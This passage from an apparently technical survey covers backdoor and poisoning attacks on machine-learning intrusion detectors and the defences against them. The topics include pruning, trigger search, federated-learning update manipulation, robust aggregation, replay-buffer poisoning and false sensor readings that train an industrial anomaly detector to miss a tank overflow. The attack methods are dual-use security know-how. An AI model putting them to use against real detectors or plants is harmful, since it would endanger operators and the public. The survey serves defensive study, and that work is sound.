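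The mistake is understandable because both features depend on the timing of the replies. An analyst who checked the top two or three features would still find the trigger, but a program that deleted training data based on the top feature alone would delete the wrong flows.

The ranking can help a defender decide where to look for a backdoor, but it also can't be used to determine whether there is one. Any feature with the largest difference on one of the two measures scores at least (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.667, however small that difference is. Two clean models never behave identically, so comparing them would also produce at least one feature with a score of 0.667 or more, and possibly one above 1. The defender would need to know what scores are normal for clean detectors, and Spelter and colleagues don't report a comparison between clean detectors.

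A small trusted set adds to the problem. A reference model trained on few examples of a rare attack will treat that attack differently from the full detector, and the difference will look like drift in the features that identify the attack.

### Two repairs

Once the defender has a likely trigger, he can delete or correct the training flows that match it and train a new model. This removes the cause of the backdoor, but he needs the original training data and enough computing power to retrain. Deletion also removes any clean flows that match the trigger. If the suspicious range of durations contains 0.1% of 13 million flows, he deletes 13,000 flows to remove 130 poisoned ones. Spelter and colleagues describe this repair but give no measurements of how well it works.

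The researchers did measure the other repair, neuron pruning. They ran flows with and without the trigger through the network and ranked the neurons by how much their outputs differed between the two. They set the weights of the highest-ranked neurons to zero, a few at a time, and measured the attack success rate after each round until it was low enough. Finally, they fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on a small set of clean flows that had not been used to train it before. This table gives the results for password guessing.

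| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of flows | Attack success rate before | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

Pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases. The exception was the lowest rate at which the backdoor had worked every time. Spelter and colleagues point this out but don't explain it. They give only one figure for each rate, so the exception could be an accident of a single training run.

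Very low poisoning rates seem to make pruning harder for image classifiers. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), an older pruning method reduced a classifier's accuracy on clean images to 14% when the poisoning rate was 0.05%. A newer method left it at 56%, or 77% after fine-tuning. The suggested reason is that the neurons that respond to a rare trigger are hard to tell apart from those that do ordinary work. This can't fully explain the 26%, because pruning worked well at the two lower poisoning rates.

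Spelter and colleagues say the pruned detector performed normally on ordinary traffic, but they don't report how many neurons they removed or the accuracy for each kind of attack. An operator would want both figures, since overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the detector catches rare attacks.

### Why pruning failed in 2019

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced pruning as a defence against backdoors and tested it on faces, speech and traffic signs. In those experiments, backdoored networks had neurons that were almost inactive on clean inputs but became active when the trigger appeared. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore run clean data through the network and remove the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy starts to fall. On the speech recogniser, this reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 13% but lowered accuracy by about 4%. Fine-tuning afterwards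 reduced the success rate to 2% and restored accuracy.

Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried the same defence on network traffic, and it failed. They imagined a security company that sells a detector with a backdoor. The trigger was a slight variation in time to live within one flow, which occurred naturally in only seven of more than two million flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 of about 2.3 million in the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset. The backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the time in both a neural network and a random forest.

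Bachl and colleagues could not remove the backdoor by pruning the least active neurons, whether from the whole network, its last layer or its first layer. Pruning too many neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic. When they checked how closely each neuron's activity followed the trigger, they found that most neurons took part in both the backdoor and the classification of ordinary traffic. Fine-tuning needed more computation than training a new network from scratch, and combining it with pruning helped noticeably only when they pruned the first layer, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017.

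The most important difference from the 2026 experiments is probably that Spelter and colleagues looked for the trigger first and then used it to choose the neurons. Bachl and colleagues had to guess which neurons mattered from clean traffic alone. The datasets and triggers also differed, so this comparison is not conclusive, but another experiment suggests the same thing.

Høyheim and colleagues also used time to live as the trigger, placing it in 1% of their flows, and located it before repairing the network. For any single flow, the output of a network with ReLU neurons is a weighted sum of that flow's features, because inactive neurons contribute nothing. Each feature's contribution to the output is its value multiplied by its weight. Høyheim and colleagues used these contributions to group the flows that the detector had classified as harmless. One group contained 3,233 flows, all with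 a maximum time to live of 66, while ordinary traffic had values from 62 to 64.

The researchers then deleted the connections that the suspicious group typically used between that feature and the first hidden layer. Without retraining, the detector went from catching 5.2% of attacks with the trigger to catching 90.9%, the same as without the trigger. When the trigger was in two features, the suspicious contributions were less distinct, but detection still rose from 0% to 90.5%. The test was fairly easy, because the trigger value never occurred in ordinary traffic and the researchers were looking for a backdoor they had planted themselves.

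### Plots and pruned branches

Bachl and colleagues had more success with two other methods. One of them, the partial dependence plot, shows how a model responds to one feature. To draw it, they set the feature to the same value w in every row and average the model's outputs, then repeat this for other values:

average output at w = (f(row 1 with w) + … + f(row N with w)) / N,

where f is the probability of an attack. Spelter and colleagues' search does much the same when it sets a feature to a fixed value, except that a program reads the result instead of a person.

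For the backdoored neural network, the plot had a deep notch at small variations in time to live, though there is no good reason for such a small variation to make traffic look much safer. The average time to live also strongly affected the classification, but nobody had planted that effect. It arose because attacks and harmless traffic happened to have different values in both datasets. An attacker could exploit either fault, so a defender might want to correct both, but the plot alone doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the data.

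The other method removes backdoors from random forests. A backdoor in a decision tree needs a branch that leads flows with the trigger to a "harmless" verdict. If no clean validation data reach the end of that branch, the defender can cut it off with little effect on ordinary traffic. Bachl and colleagues removed the least used branch ends first. In the best version, they considered only those with a "harmless" verdict and broke ties by removing the shallower ones first.

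On UNSW-NB15, pruning brought the backdoor's success close to zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the branch ends removed, and the method still worked with 1% of the original validation data. On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to legitimate flows in the dataset whose time to live varies, which use some of the same branches as the trigger. Pruning works best when the trigger never occurs naturally.

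### Letting classifiers disagree about the data

A defender who still has the training data can also try to clean it without knowing the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models*, Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues (2021) describe a method they call nested training. They train several different classifiers on different subsets of the data and look for examples on which the classifiers disagree. Label sanitising instead compares an example with its neighbours.

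*Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, Chadha's poster on the same work, describes how the defender ranks all examples by disagreement, adds them to the training set in that order, starting with the least disagreement, trains a new model and monitors its performance. For example, if ten classifiers vote ten to none on one flow and six to four on another, the defender adds the first flow early. The second comes later, and if performance drops when flows like it are added, the defender leaves them out. In a later version, described in *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022), the defender uses the disagreement directly to decide whether to keep an example.

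Venkatesan and colleagues tested the method against an availability attack that placed mislabelled examples very close to chosen training points. The attack reduced accuracy from 95% to below 50%. An ensemble of ten SVMs resisted poisoning rates of up to 30%, thousands of times the rates in the 2026 backdoor tests.

The two results are hard to compare, however. When mislabelled examples closely resemble correctly labelled ones, their labels conflict, so classifiers trained on different subsets will often disagree about them. A backdoor's examples are unlike most of the data, so few similar examples have conflicting labels. If each of the ten subsets contains enough backdoor examples, all ten classifiers could learn the same false rule and agree on it.

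Genuine changes in traffic, such as a new application, also cause disagreement. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues proposed distinguishing such changes from poisoning by adding random noise to a flow and measuring how much the model's output changes. Noise that damages a trigger can reverse the model's classification, so they expected the output to change most for flows with a trigger, less for new kinds of unpoisoned traffic, and least for familiar traffic. Their preliminary results on a network detector and an Android malware detector matched this expectation, but the amount of noise needs careful tuning, because too little leaves the trigger intact and too much makes the output unstable for every flow.

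### What each method needs, and how an attacker might respond

| Method | What the defender needs | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search with a reference model (Spelter and colleagues) | The model, sample attacks and a small trusted set | Triggers spread over several features |
| Partial dependence plots (Bachl and colleagues) | The model, typical traffic and someone who knows what a sensible curve looks like | Datasets with many accidental patterns |
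| Removing unused branches (Bachl and colleagues) | A random forest and clean validation data | Triggers that also occur in ordinary traffic |
| Removing connections (Høyheim and colleagues) | A network with ReLU or similar neurons, data that contain the trigger, and an analyst | Triggers that were never in the data available |
| Nested training (Venkatesan and colleagues) | The training data and the time to train many models | Poison on which the classifiers agree |

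An attacker who knew about the one-feature search would presumably use a combination of features, each harmless alone. Spelter and colleagues showed that such triggers are very effective, but the scores they report are all for single features. A defender could search pairs of features, but this takes far more computation. With 80 features and 20 values for each, testing every combination of values for every pair on 1,000 attacks takes about 1.3 billion verdicts, compared with 1.6 million for single features. The defender could reduce this by searching only pairs of the most influential features, which an attacker is likely to use anyway.

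*Fine-Pruning* showed that an attacker who controls the training can also defeat pruning by forcing the backdoor to share neurons with ordinary behaviour. Removing the inactive neurons then leaves the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning works better in this case because training on clean data changes the shared neurons, which is a good reason to use both methods. An attacker who can only add or alter training data has much less control over which neurons the network uses, though Bachl and colleagues' results suggest that the sharing can happen unintentionally.

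The trusted set is the most attractive target for an attacker. If it contains the trigger with the attacker's label, the reference model also learns the backdoor, and the difference between the models shrinks. If supposedly clean validation data contain the trigger, they keep the trigger's branches in use, and fine-tuning on them would strengthen the backdoor. A defender should therefore not take the trusted set from the same source as the rest of the training data, even though a random sample from that source would be easiest to obtain. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, a random sample of 10,000 flows has only about a 10% chance of containing any poisoned flows, but an attacker who knows how the defender chooses the sample can raise that chance.

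## Detectors trained jointly by many networks: poisoning federated learning

In federated learning, several networks train one detector together without sharing their traffic. Nobody can therefore inspect all the training data, which a defender who suspects poisoning can usually do. A central server sends every site the same model. Each site trains it on local traffic and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round.

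Sites with more data usually have more influence on the shared model. If a site with 3,000 flows raises a weight by 0.4 and a site with 1,000 flows lowers it by 0.4, the shared weight changes by (3,000 × 0.4 − 1,000 × 0.4) / 4,000 = +0.2.

### Why networks train together

One reason to train detectors jointly is that traffic records can be hard to collect in one place. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, point out that these records may count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The other reason is that each network sees only some of the attacks in circulation.

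Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured the second benefit in *PVBRF-ID*. They divided Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of industrial device traffic with 14 types of attack, unevenly among ten simulated sites. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one. Sites that trained alone averaged 0.536, and the federated detector reached 0.706. Pooling all the traffic would have raised the score only slightly further, to 0.716. At one site, federation raised recall from 38% to 61% for password attacks and from 73% to 100% for man-in-the-middle attacks.

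The drawback is that the server cannot check what traffic produced the 2,319 numbers it receives from each site. Aljumaily and colleagues could still estimate each site's mix of traffic types well from these updates alone, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A company may not want others to know which attacks it suffers.

Some systems therefore hide the updates too, with a technique called secure aggregation. A site can split an update of 1.0 into two random-looking shares, say 7.3 and −6.3, and send one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the two totals together give the sum of all the updates. Neither server can recover any single update unless they collude. However, hiding individual updates also prevents the servers from checking them for anything unusual.

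### Infected devices in ordinary homes

The main study of poisoning in this setting is *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020). They attacked DÏoT, a federated anomaly detector for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. In each home, the router (which they call a security gateway) watches the devices' traffic and trains a neural network on the order in which packets normally arrive. The homes share one model for each type of device. Sharing helps with simple sensors, which send so little traffic that one home would need a long time to collect enough for training.

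The attacker controls devices in some of the homes, but not the gateways or the server. The infected devices mix attack traffic into their normal traffic, and the gateway trains on both as if they were normal. The attack has to get past two checks. The gateway's current detector may flag the traffic and leave it out of the training data, and the server may reject a model that looks unlike the others.

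Nguyen and colleagues tested the first check with traffic from Mirai, malware that turns household devices into a botnet. They added increasing amounts of it to 7,688 windows of normal traffic from five types of device until the detector raised an alert. On average, this happened when the malicious traffic equaled 36.7% of the normal traffic. They give all their poisoning rates as a ratio to normal traffic, so a rate of 35% means 35 malicious packets for every 100 normal ones, or about 26% of the total. A quarter of a site's training traffic is far more than the backdoors in flow classifiers needed, though Nguyen and colleagues call the injected amounts small.

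The full data came from 46 real devices, plus five that the researchers had infected with Mirai. In the main test, 100 gateways each had about 3,000 packets from one type of device. With 20 of the gateways poisoned at a rate of 35%, the shared model accepted all malicious traffic as normal. It still accepted all harmless traffic, so no extra false alarms would have warned the operator. The attack fell short of complete success only when 5% or fewer of the gateways were poisoned.

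A fifth of the participants can outweigh the rest, probably because the honest gateways' updates do little to counter the change. Those gateways have never seen Mirai traffic, so their data contain nothing that would train the model to reject it. The attacker also needs no separate trigger, because the model has learned to accept the malware's own traffic.

The researchers then tried two defences. The first sorted the 100 models into two clusters by their distance from each other and threw out the smaller cluster. With 25 poisoned gateways, this caught the attack at a poisoning rate of 30% but failed at 20%, where the model accepted all the malicious traffic within three rounds. The second defence limited the size of each update and added random noise to the average. The attack still succeeded completely after four rounds. At the highest noise level, the detector also rejected 5.8% of normal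 traffic, a false positive rate that would make it useless even if the defence had stopped the attack.

The test favoured the first defence because all the gateways had traffic from the same type of device, so the honest models should have been fairly alike. On the other hand, a fifth of the gateways is a lot to compromise. In a product with a million customers, it means infected devices in 200,000 homes, although in a federation of ten companies it means only two compromised companies. When few sites are compromised, averaging can help the defender by diluting their contribution. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) builds a defence on this dilution and also excludes sites whose data look contaminated, but it leaves sites with differing normal traffic to future work.

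### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

In the 2020 attack, every gateway ran the training correctly, but on bad data. An attacker who controls a participant can also skip the training and send any model update he chooses. This is usually called model poisoning, and it is much more powerful because the update doesn't have to be one that training could produce.

Aljumaily and colleagues tried both with two malicious sites out of ten. When the two sites changed every label to the next class on the list, macro-F1 under plain averaging fell by only 0.033. When they instead reversed their honest updates and multiplied them by four, macro-F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.091. At that scale, two reversed updates can cancel eight honest ones. If every honest update were u, the total would be 8u + 2 × (−4u) = 0, and the shared model would learn nothing.

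Poisoned data can also do more harm to the site that holds them than to the federation. *BRFID* (2026) describes three sites that each train decision trees and pool them into one voting forest. One site flipped labels at a rate of 60%. Its own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the pooled forest stayed stable because clean trees outnumbered poisoned ones two to one. This was a single run, but it suggests that a server with some clean data could spot a poisoned site by testing each site's trees separately.

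### Averages that resist outliers

Take five sites that propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 11 to the same weight.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 11) / 5 | 3.0 |
| Median | Middle value of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 11 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 | 1.03 |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 2) / 5 | 1.2 |

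One dishonest site triples the mean but leaves the median unchanged. The server computes the median and the trimmed mean separately for each weight, but it normally clips an update as a whole, scaling down all of its numbers in proportion if the update's overall size exceeds the limit. This limits exaggerated updates, but as *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes, flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size, which clipping doesn't change.

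Similarity filtering looks at whole updates and drops those that don't fit. A rule called multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. Other filters compare the direction of an update u with that of a reference r, using the cosine

(u · r) / (length of u × length of r),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The reversed updates above would score close to −1 against an honest reference, however small the attacker made them.

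The reference must come from a source the attacker can't influence. When Aljumaily and colleagues used the previous round's average, two malicious sites out of ten gradually shifted it in their direction, until the server was rejecting 85% of honest updates and macro-F1 had fallen to 0.012. This resembles the Boiling Frog attack on the Abilene detector. Computing the reference from a trusted set of 1,500 flows prevented the collapse.

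### When honest sites look like attackers

All of these rules assume that honest sites roughly agree. Suppose the weight in question helps to recognise a break-in that only one site has suffered. The other four sites propose changes of 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0, and the site that suffered the break-in proposes 10. The mean is 2.0 and the median is 0.0, so taking the median discards the knowledge that the sites joined the federation to get. The server cannot tell from these five numbers whether the fifth site is honest or an attacker.

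In the ten-site experiment, multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 40.7% from the least typical third. When the server instead limited updates to 1.5 times the length of the reference, it rejected 43.5% of honest updates, also mostly from unusual sites. Raising the limit to 3.5 times reduced these rejections to under 1% and removed the difference between typical and unusual sites, but it let a malicious site send an update more than twice as long as the stricter limit allowed.

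Detection fell less than one would expect from these figures. Without an attack, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean both scored 0.690, against 0.706 for plain averaging. Most attack types occurred at more than one site, so excluding a site rarely removed the only examples of an attack type. Detection would presumably fall more in federations whose members differ more.

A median can also be easy to poison when an event is rare, even if most participants are honest, because few of them will have reported it. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes work at the security company F-Secure on a detector that learns which programs normally start which others on people's computers. The detector doesn't use network traffic, but it faces the same problem. Of 3,149 computers, at most five honest ones had reported any of the program pairs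 that the attacker wanted to pass off as common. The server took the median over only the computers that reported a pair, so five attackers defeated it for almost every pair, and ten, or 0.3% of the computers, defeated it every time.

The same rules also distorted the model even without an attack. With a median or heavy trimming, some rare and suspicious pairs ended up in the most common category, which is what an attacker would want. F-Secure's researchers concluded that these rules weren't worth using for their detector.

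Noise added for privacy makes rare attacks even harder to learn. Tory and colleagues combined a median with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can infer about a single record. At their strongest privacy setting, the detector's overall F1 fell from 0.954 to 0.738, and it caught 52.5% of shellcode attacks and one of only five worms. The main tests all used the median, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the median and how much from the noise.

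### Tests on intrusion data in 2025 and 2026

Aljumaily and colleagues compared the rules under several attacks, averaging over ten runs. Their own method combines the cosine check with a size limit and clipping. The adaptive attacker in the table knows the server's limits and sends harmful updates that stay just inside them.

| Rule | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, 2 of 10 sites send reversed updates | Macro-F1, 3 of 10 sites adaptive | Attack success rate, backdoor from 2 of 10 sites |
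|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |
| Cosine check, size limit and clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 99% |

Their method works on hidden updates, which the trimmed mean and multi-Krum can't do without modification. With clipping, it needs about 27 times as much communication as plain averaging, though this is an estimate because they simulated some of the cryptography. Multi-Krum did best against the adaptive attacker, but that attacker had adapted to the cosine check, not to multi-Krum.

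The backdoor results in the last column are the most worrying. The backdoor updates were small and pointed in nearly the same direction as honest ones, so the cosine check accepted them. Multi-Krum's 40% is an average over ten runs, with the backdoor working fully in five and hardly at all in the other five. The trimmed mean did well, probably because a backdoor changes a few weights in a way that no honest site does, and trimming each weight separately removes those changes. It would also remove what a single site had learned about a rare attack.

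*GShield*, by Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), describes a defence that learns what honest updates look like before any attack begins. In the opening rounds, the server measures how similar the sites' updates are, splits the sites into two clusters and records the mean and standard deviation of similarity in the larger one. It then rejects any site whose similarity lies too many standard deviations from the mean. The researchers tested this with 50 sites, two public traffic datasets and an attack that relabelled one class as another. The table gives the recall for the relabelled class after five clean opening rounds. FLAME is an older defence that combines clustering with clipping.

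| Defence | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 5% of sites malicious | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 25% malicious | CIC-Darknet2020, 5% malicious | CIC-Darknet2020, 25% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 86.3% | 54.0% | 36.1% | 0.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.2% | 53.0% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| Median | 67.8% | 59.9% | 35.3% | 0% |
| FLAME | 85.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
| GShield | 91.1% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 76.8% |

The detector's overall F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was at least 0.95 in all these cases, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed the attack. GShield's lead is large, but the experiment guaranteed the method's main assumption by introducing malicious sites only after the clean rounds. A device already infected when the federation starts would help define what counts as honest. The paper's text also attributes some results to a different dataset than its table does, so the results for each dataset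 are less certain than the overall pattern.

In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of a defence, the trimmed mean, doing harm. They split N-BaIoT, a collection of household device traffic, very unevenly among 20 sites and had the malicious sites relabel harmless traffic as attacks. Accuracy stayed at 97.4% with plain averaging but fell to 45.9% with the trimmed mean, whose F1 of 0.63 is what a detector would score by calling everything an attack. When the malicious sites instead relabelled attacks as harmless, the detector trained with the trimmed mean caught no attacks. Perhaps the honest updates were so scattered that trimming removed many of them and kept the poisoned ones, which resembled each other. This result may not be typical, because Aljumaily's group saw nothing like it with less uneven sites, and the two tables of results in *SecureDyn-FL*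 don't give the share of malicious sites. When malicious sites scaled up their updates, plain averaging failed as badly as the trimmed mean.

### How far a trusted set helps

Several recent defences give the server a trusted dataset to score each site's model. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) asked how much of these defences' reported success comes from flaws in the tests. Some earlier experiments had drawn the trusted dataset from the participants' own data, reported a single run, or given the filter the attacker's exact trigger. The last flaw matters most, since a filter that knew the trigger reduced the attack success rate from 49% to 12% in Tusar and Sazid's tests.

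Without that knowledge, the result depended on how conspicuous the trigger was. Two of ten sites planted a backdoor by adding a fixed number of standard deviations to several features. FLTrust weights each update by its cosine similarity to a trusted reference, and RepGuard, the researchers' own method, also compares how the models internally represent trusted traffic. When the two sites added 0.5 standard deviations, the attack success rate was 40% under plain averaging, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. When they added 2 or more, it was close to 100% with all three.

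When the trigger added five standard deviations to each chosen feature, no defence helped against the backdoor on two of the three datasets. On the third, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the best version of RepGuard cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 40%. Defences still raised macro-F1 where the backdoor got through. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, under a combined attack on updates and data, macro-F1 was 0.296 with plain averaging, 0.626 with FLTrust and 0.683 with RepGuard. These triggers exist only in feature space, though, and a sender may find it hard to shift several features of real traffic that far.

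Nguyen and colleagues suggested moving part of the defence to the gateways, which have access to traffic that the server doesn't. A gateway could discard suspicious traffic before training if its detector were made sensitive enough to pick up small amounts of it. This protects against infected devices but not against a participant who fabricates updates.

F-Secure's researchers tried a filter on real participants for three months. It learned what a normal submission looks like from about 250,000 examples, then rejected around 40 of the more than 40,000 submissions that arrived each day. As far as the researchers knew, nobody was attacking. They investigated 20 computers whose submissions the filter had repeatedly rejected. The rejections were justified for four of them: one was malfunctioning, two were undergoing security tests, and one belonged to someone who was apparently analysing malware.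 Most of the others were servers doing routine maintenance, computers with rare but harmless software, or machines where someone had just installed something.

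## Detectors that store examples and keep learning: poisoning the memory

Newly installed software changes the traffic on a network, and researchers call such changes drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, since attackers change their methods too. Detectors therefore need retraining, and some store old examples for this purpose. Anyone who corrupts that store can influence the detector for as long as the corrupted examples stay in it.

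### Forgetting and the replay buffer

The way to update a neural network that takes the fewest resources is to fine-tune it on recent traffic. But this changes the same weights that the network uses to recognise older attacks, and nothing in the recent traffic keeps those weights intact. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, on CIC-IDS-2017 in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*. After fine-tuning on new kinds of attack, a network caught 98.3% of the new attacks but only 10.4% of the old ones.

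Retraining on all past traffic would prevent it, but the history keeps growing, and privacy rules may forbid storing it. Zha and colleagues' own method stores no traffic. It keeps the network's first layer unchanged, averages the old and new weights, and trains the new network to represent traffic much as the old one did. The method caught 98.8% of the new attacks and 75.4% of the old ones.

The usual compromise is a replay buffer, a small sample of old labelled traffic that the defender mixes into every update. The network then minimises

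(loss on the new examples) + (loss on the stored examples).

A wrong label in the buffer affects every update until someone removes it, whereas one among the new examples affects only one update. If a weekly update makes ten passes through its data, the network trains 520 times on a flow that stays in the buffer for a year, compared with ten times on a flow used in only one update. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that ordinary backdoors fade in models that keep learning, because later updates change the weights. A stored example with the trigger would presumably renew the backdoor at each update.

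### Poisoning a transformer's buffer

Ariffin et al. tested this on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer represents each field of a flow record in the context of the others, so its representation of a port number can vary with the protocol. The final classifier gains new outputs when new types of attack appear.

They trained it on CIC-IDS-2017 in four stages, each of which introduced two of the eight classes. Harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage, along with one type of denial of service. The last stage introduced Heartbleed, an exploit that leaks a server's memory, and password guessing against SSH, a remote login service. The buffer kept a fixed percentage of every class. At 1%, it held about 5,200 harmless flows but only 62 from the first type of attack. Someone who rewrote those 62 stored flows would control everything the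 detector learned about that attack from then on.

The attacker in the experiment can write to the buffer but can't see or change the network. He either flips labels, giving every stored example a random wrong one, or plants the timing backdoor described earlier in some of the examples. The percentages in the table are buffer sizes, not poisoning rates.

| Share of each class stored | Clean buffer: accuracy, macro-F1 | All labels flipped: accuracy, macro-F1 | Backdoor: accuracy, macro-F1 |
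|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.49%, 0.935 | 0.53%, 0.207 | 99.92%, 0.968 |
| 5% | 99.87%, 0.928 | 0.52%, 0.224 | 99.82%, 0.905 |
| 10% | 99.94%, 0.995 | 0.52%, 0.208 | 97.76%, 0.893 |

After label flipping, the detector seems to have recognised the newest attacks but misclassified nearly everything older, including harmless traffic. The newest classes, Heartbleed and SSH password guessing, had just arrived with correct labels. They make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows, or 0.52%, which is almost exactly the detector's accuracy. Its macro-F1 of 0.207 is also what an average of 0.83 for those two classes and zero for the other six would give. Ariffin et al. write instead that the detector put almost everything into a single class and could not learn even the newest ones, but its macro-F1 would then be close to zero, as their network's was (0.001) when they fine-tuned it without a buffer.

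The collapse would probably be milder on a real network, where fresh harmless traffic arrives with every update and contradicts the false labels. Ariffin et al. did not test poisoning under those conditions, but they found that with fresh harmless traffic and no buffer, final accuracy was 77% and macro-F1 0.354. A detector that never raised an alert would also be about 77% accurate on this data, so a detector could stop detecting most of the old attacks without its operator seeing a large drop in accuracy.

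The backdoor worked on both old and new attacks, but three of its nine reported success rates are above 100%, which is impossible for a share of flows. Ariffin et al. estimated each rate by counting how many more attacks the poisoned model missed than a clean one, then dividing by the number of triggers they had just added to the test data. Triggers from earlier stages were sometimes still in that data, and one group had only 20 flows, so chance differences between the models mattered. The range of 95% to 100% given earlier covers only the other six rates, three for attacks introduced in the stage being tested and three for older ones.

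With a buffer of 1%, the backdoored detector scored higher than the clean one. The difference is probably chance, since each figure comes from a single run, but a defender would have seen nothing wrong. With a buffer of 10%, accuracy fell by about two percentage points, or roughly 22,000 extra errors per million flows, which someone might well notice.

An outsider who can't write to the buffer has to send traffic and hope the detector stores it. If the buffer keeps a random 1% of flows, it would store about ten of every 1,000 flows with the trigger. With clean-label poisoning, this is slow but not difficult.

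Models that learn without a buffer are still at risk. *PACOL* (2023) reports that label flipping does more damage to image classifiers that keep learning than to those trained once. An attacker can make the model forget an old task by slipping a few mislabeled examples of it into new data. In *BrainWash* (2023), Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues also caused forgetting in models that protect old knowledge by limiting changes to important weights. Their attacker needed only the current model and the latest task's data. Replay may still be more vulnerable. *METANOIA* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector that replays old scenarios, acknowledges that replay makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

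### False sensor readings in industrial plants

An attacker has to break in to write to a buffer, but can poison a detector through its ordinary inputs if the detector retrains on whatever raised no alert. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studies this second attack in industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. The detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs short sequences of sensor readings and pump and valve states. It raises an alert if the largest reconstruction error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

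The attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector's design. He wants, for example, to report a low water level while a tank is full, so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. He first sends false readings that teach the detector to expect the low level. Choosing these readings is a two-level optimisation problem, as in the poisoning of support vector machines.

Kravchik and colleagues computed the poison in two ways. In the simpler one, interpolation, a program tries a reading halfway between the last accepted one and the planned attack. If that raises an alert, the program tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrains on the reading and the program continues from there. For example, if the detector predicts a reading of 0 and allows errors of up to 0.2, and the attack reading is 0.6, a first poison of 0.3 would raise an alert, but 0.15 would pass and shift the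 prediction upwards. Once the detector predicts 0.4, the attack itself passes. The second method runs the training steps backwards to calculate how a small change in the poison would affect the retrained detector's error on the attack.

They tested both on recordings from water systems, including SWaT, a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. The table gives the number of poison samples that interpolation needed for four of the attacks. Each sample is a stretch of false readings. The sensor's normal range has a width of 1. The usual threshold was 0.2, and the stricter one was 0.1.

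| Readings in each sequence | Level falsely high | Level falsely very low | Level falsely low, stricter threshold | Level falls slowly, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 31 | Failed |
| 20 | 6 | 35 | 29 | Failed |
| 30 | 15 | 32 | 39 | Failed |

The detector resisted poisoning best when it used long sequences and a low threshold. In a longer sequence, a false reading has to fit with more of the readings around it. With the usual threshold, one or two samples were enough to hide the slow fall at every sequence length, because the fall produced only a small error from the start.

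Recordings can't show how a real plant reacts to false readings, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, where the controllers' reactions could reveal the poisoning or shut the plant down too early. They had to train one model to predict the plant's other signals and another to predict shutdowns. Interpolation succeeded in all four scenarios with 4 to 11 samples. In three of them the detector raised no alerts, and in the fourth it raised them just before the shutdown, too late to help. The second method was too erratic to use in this simulation.

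The attacker's knowledge of the detector's architecture also mattered. Poison designed for the autoencoder reduced the error in a detector with a different architecture, but did not hide the attack in any of the 70 combinations of settings tested.

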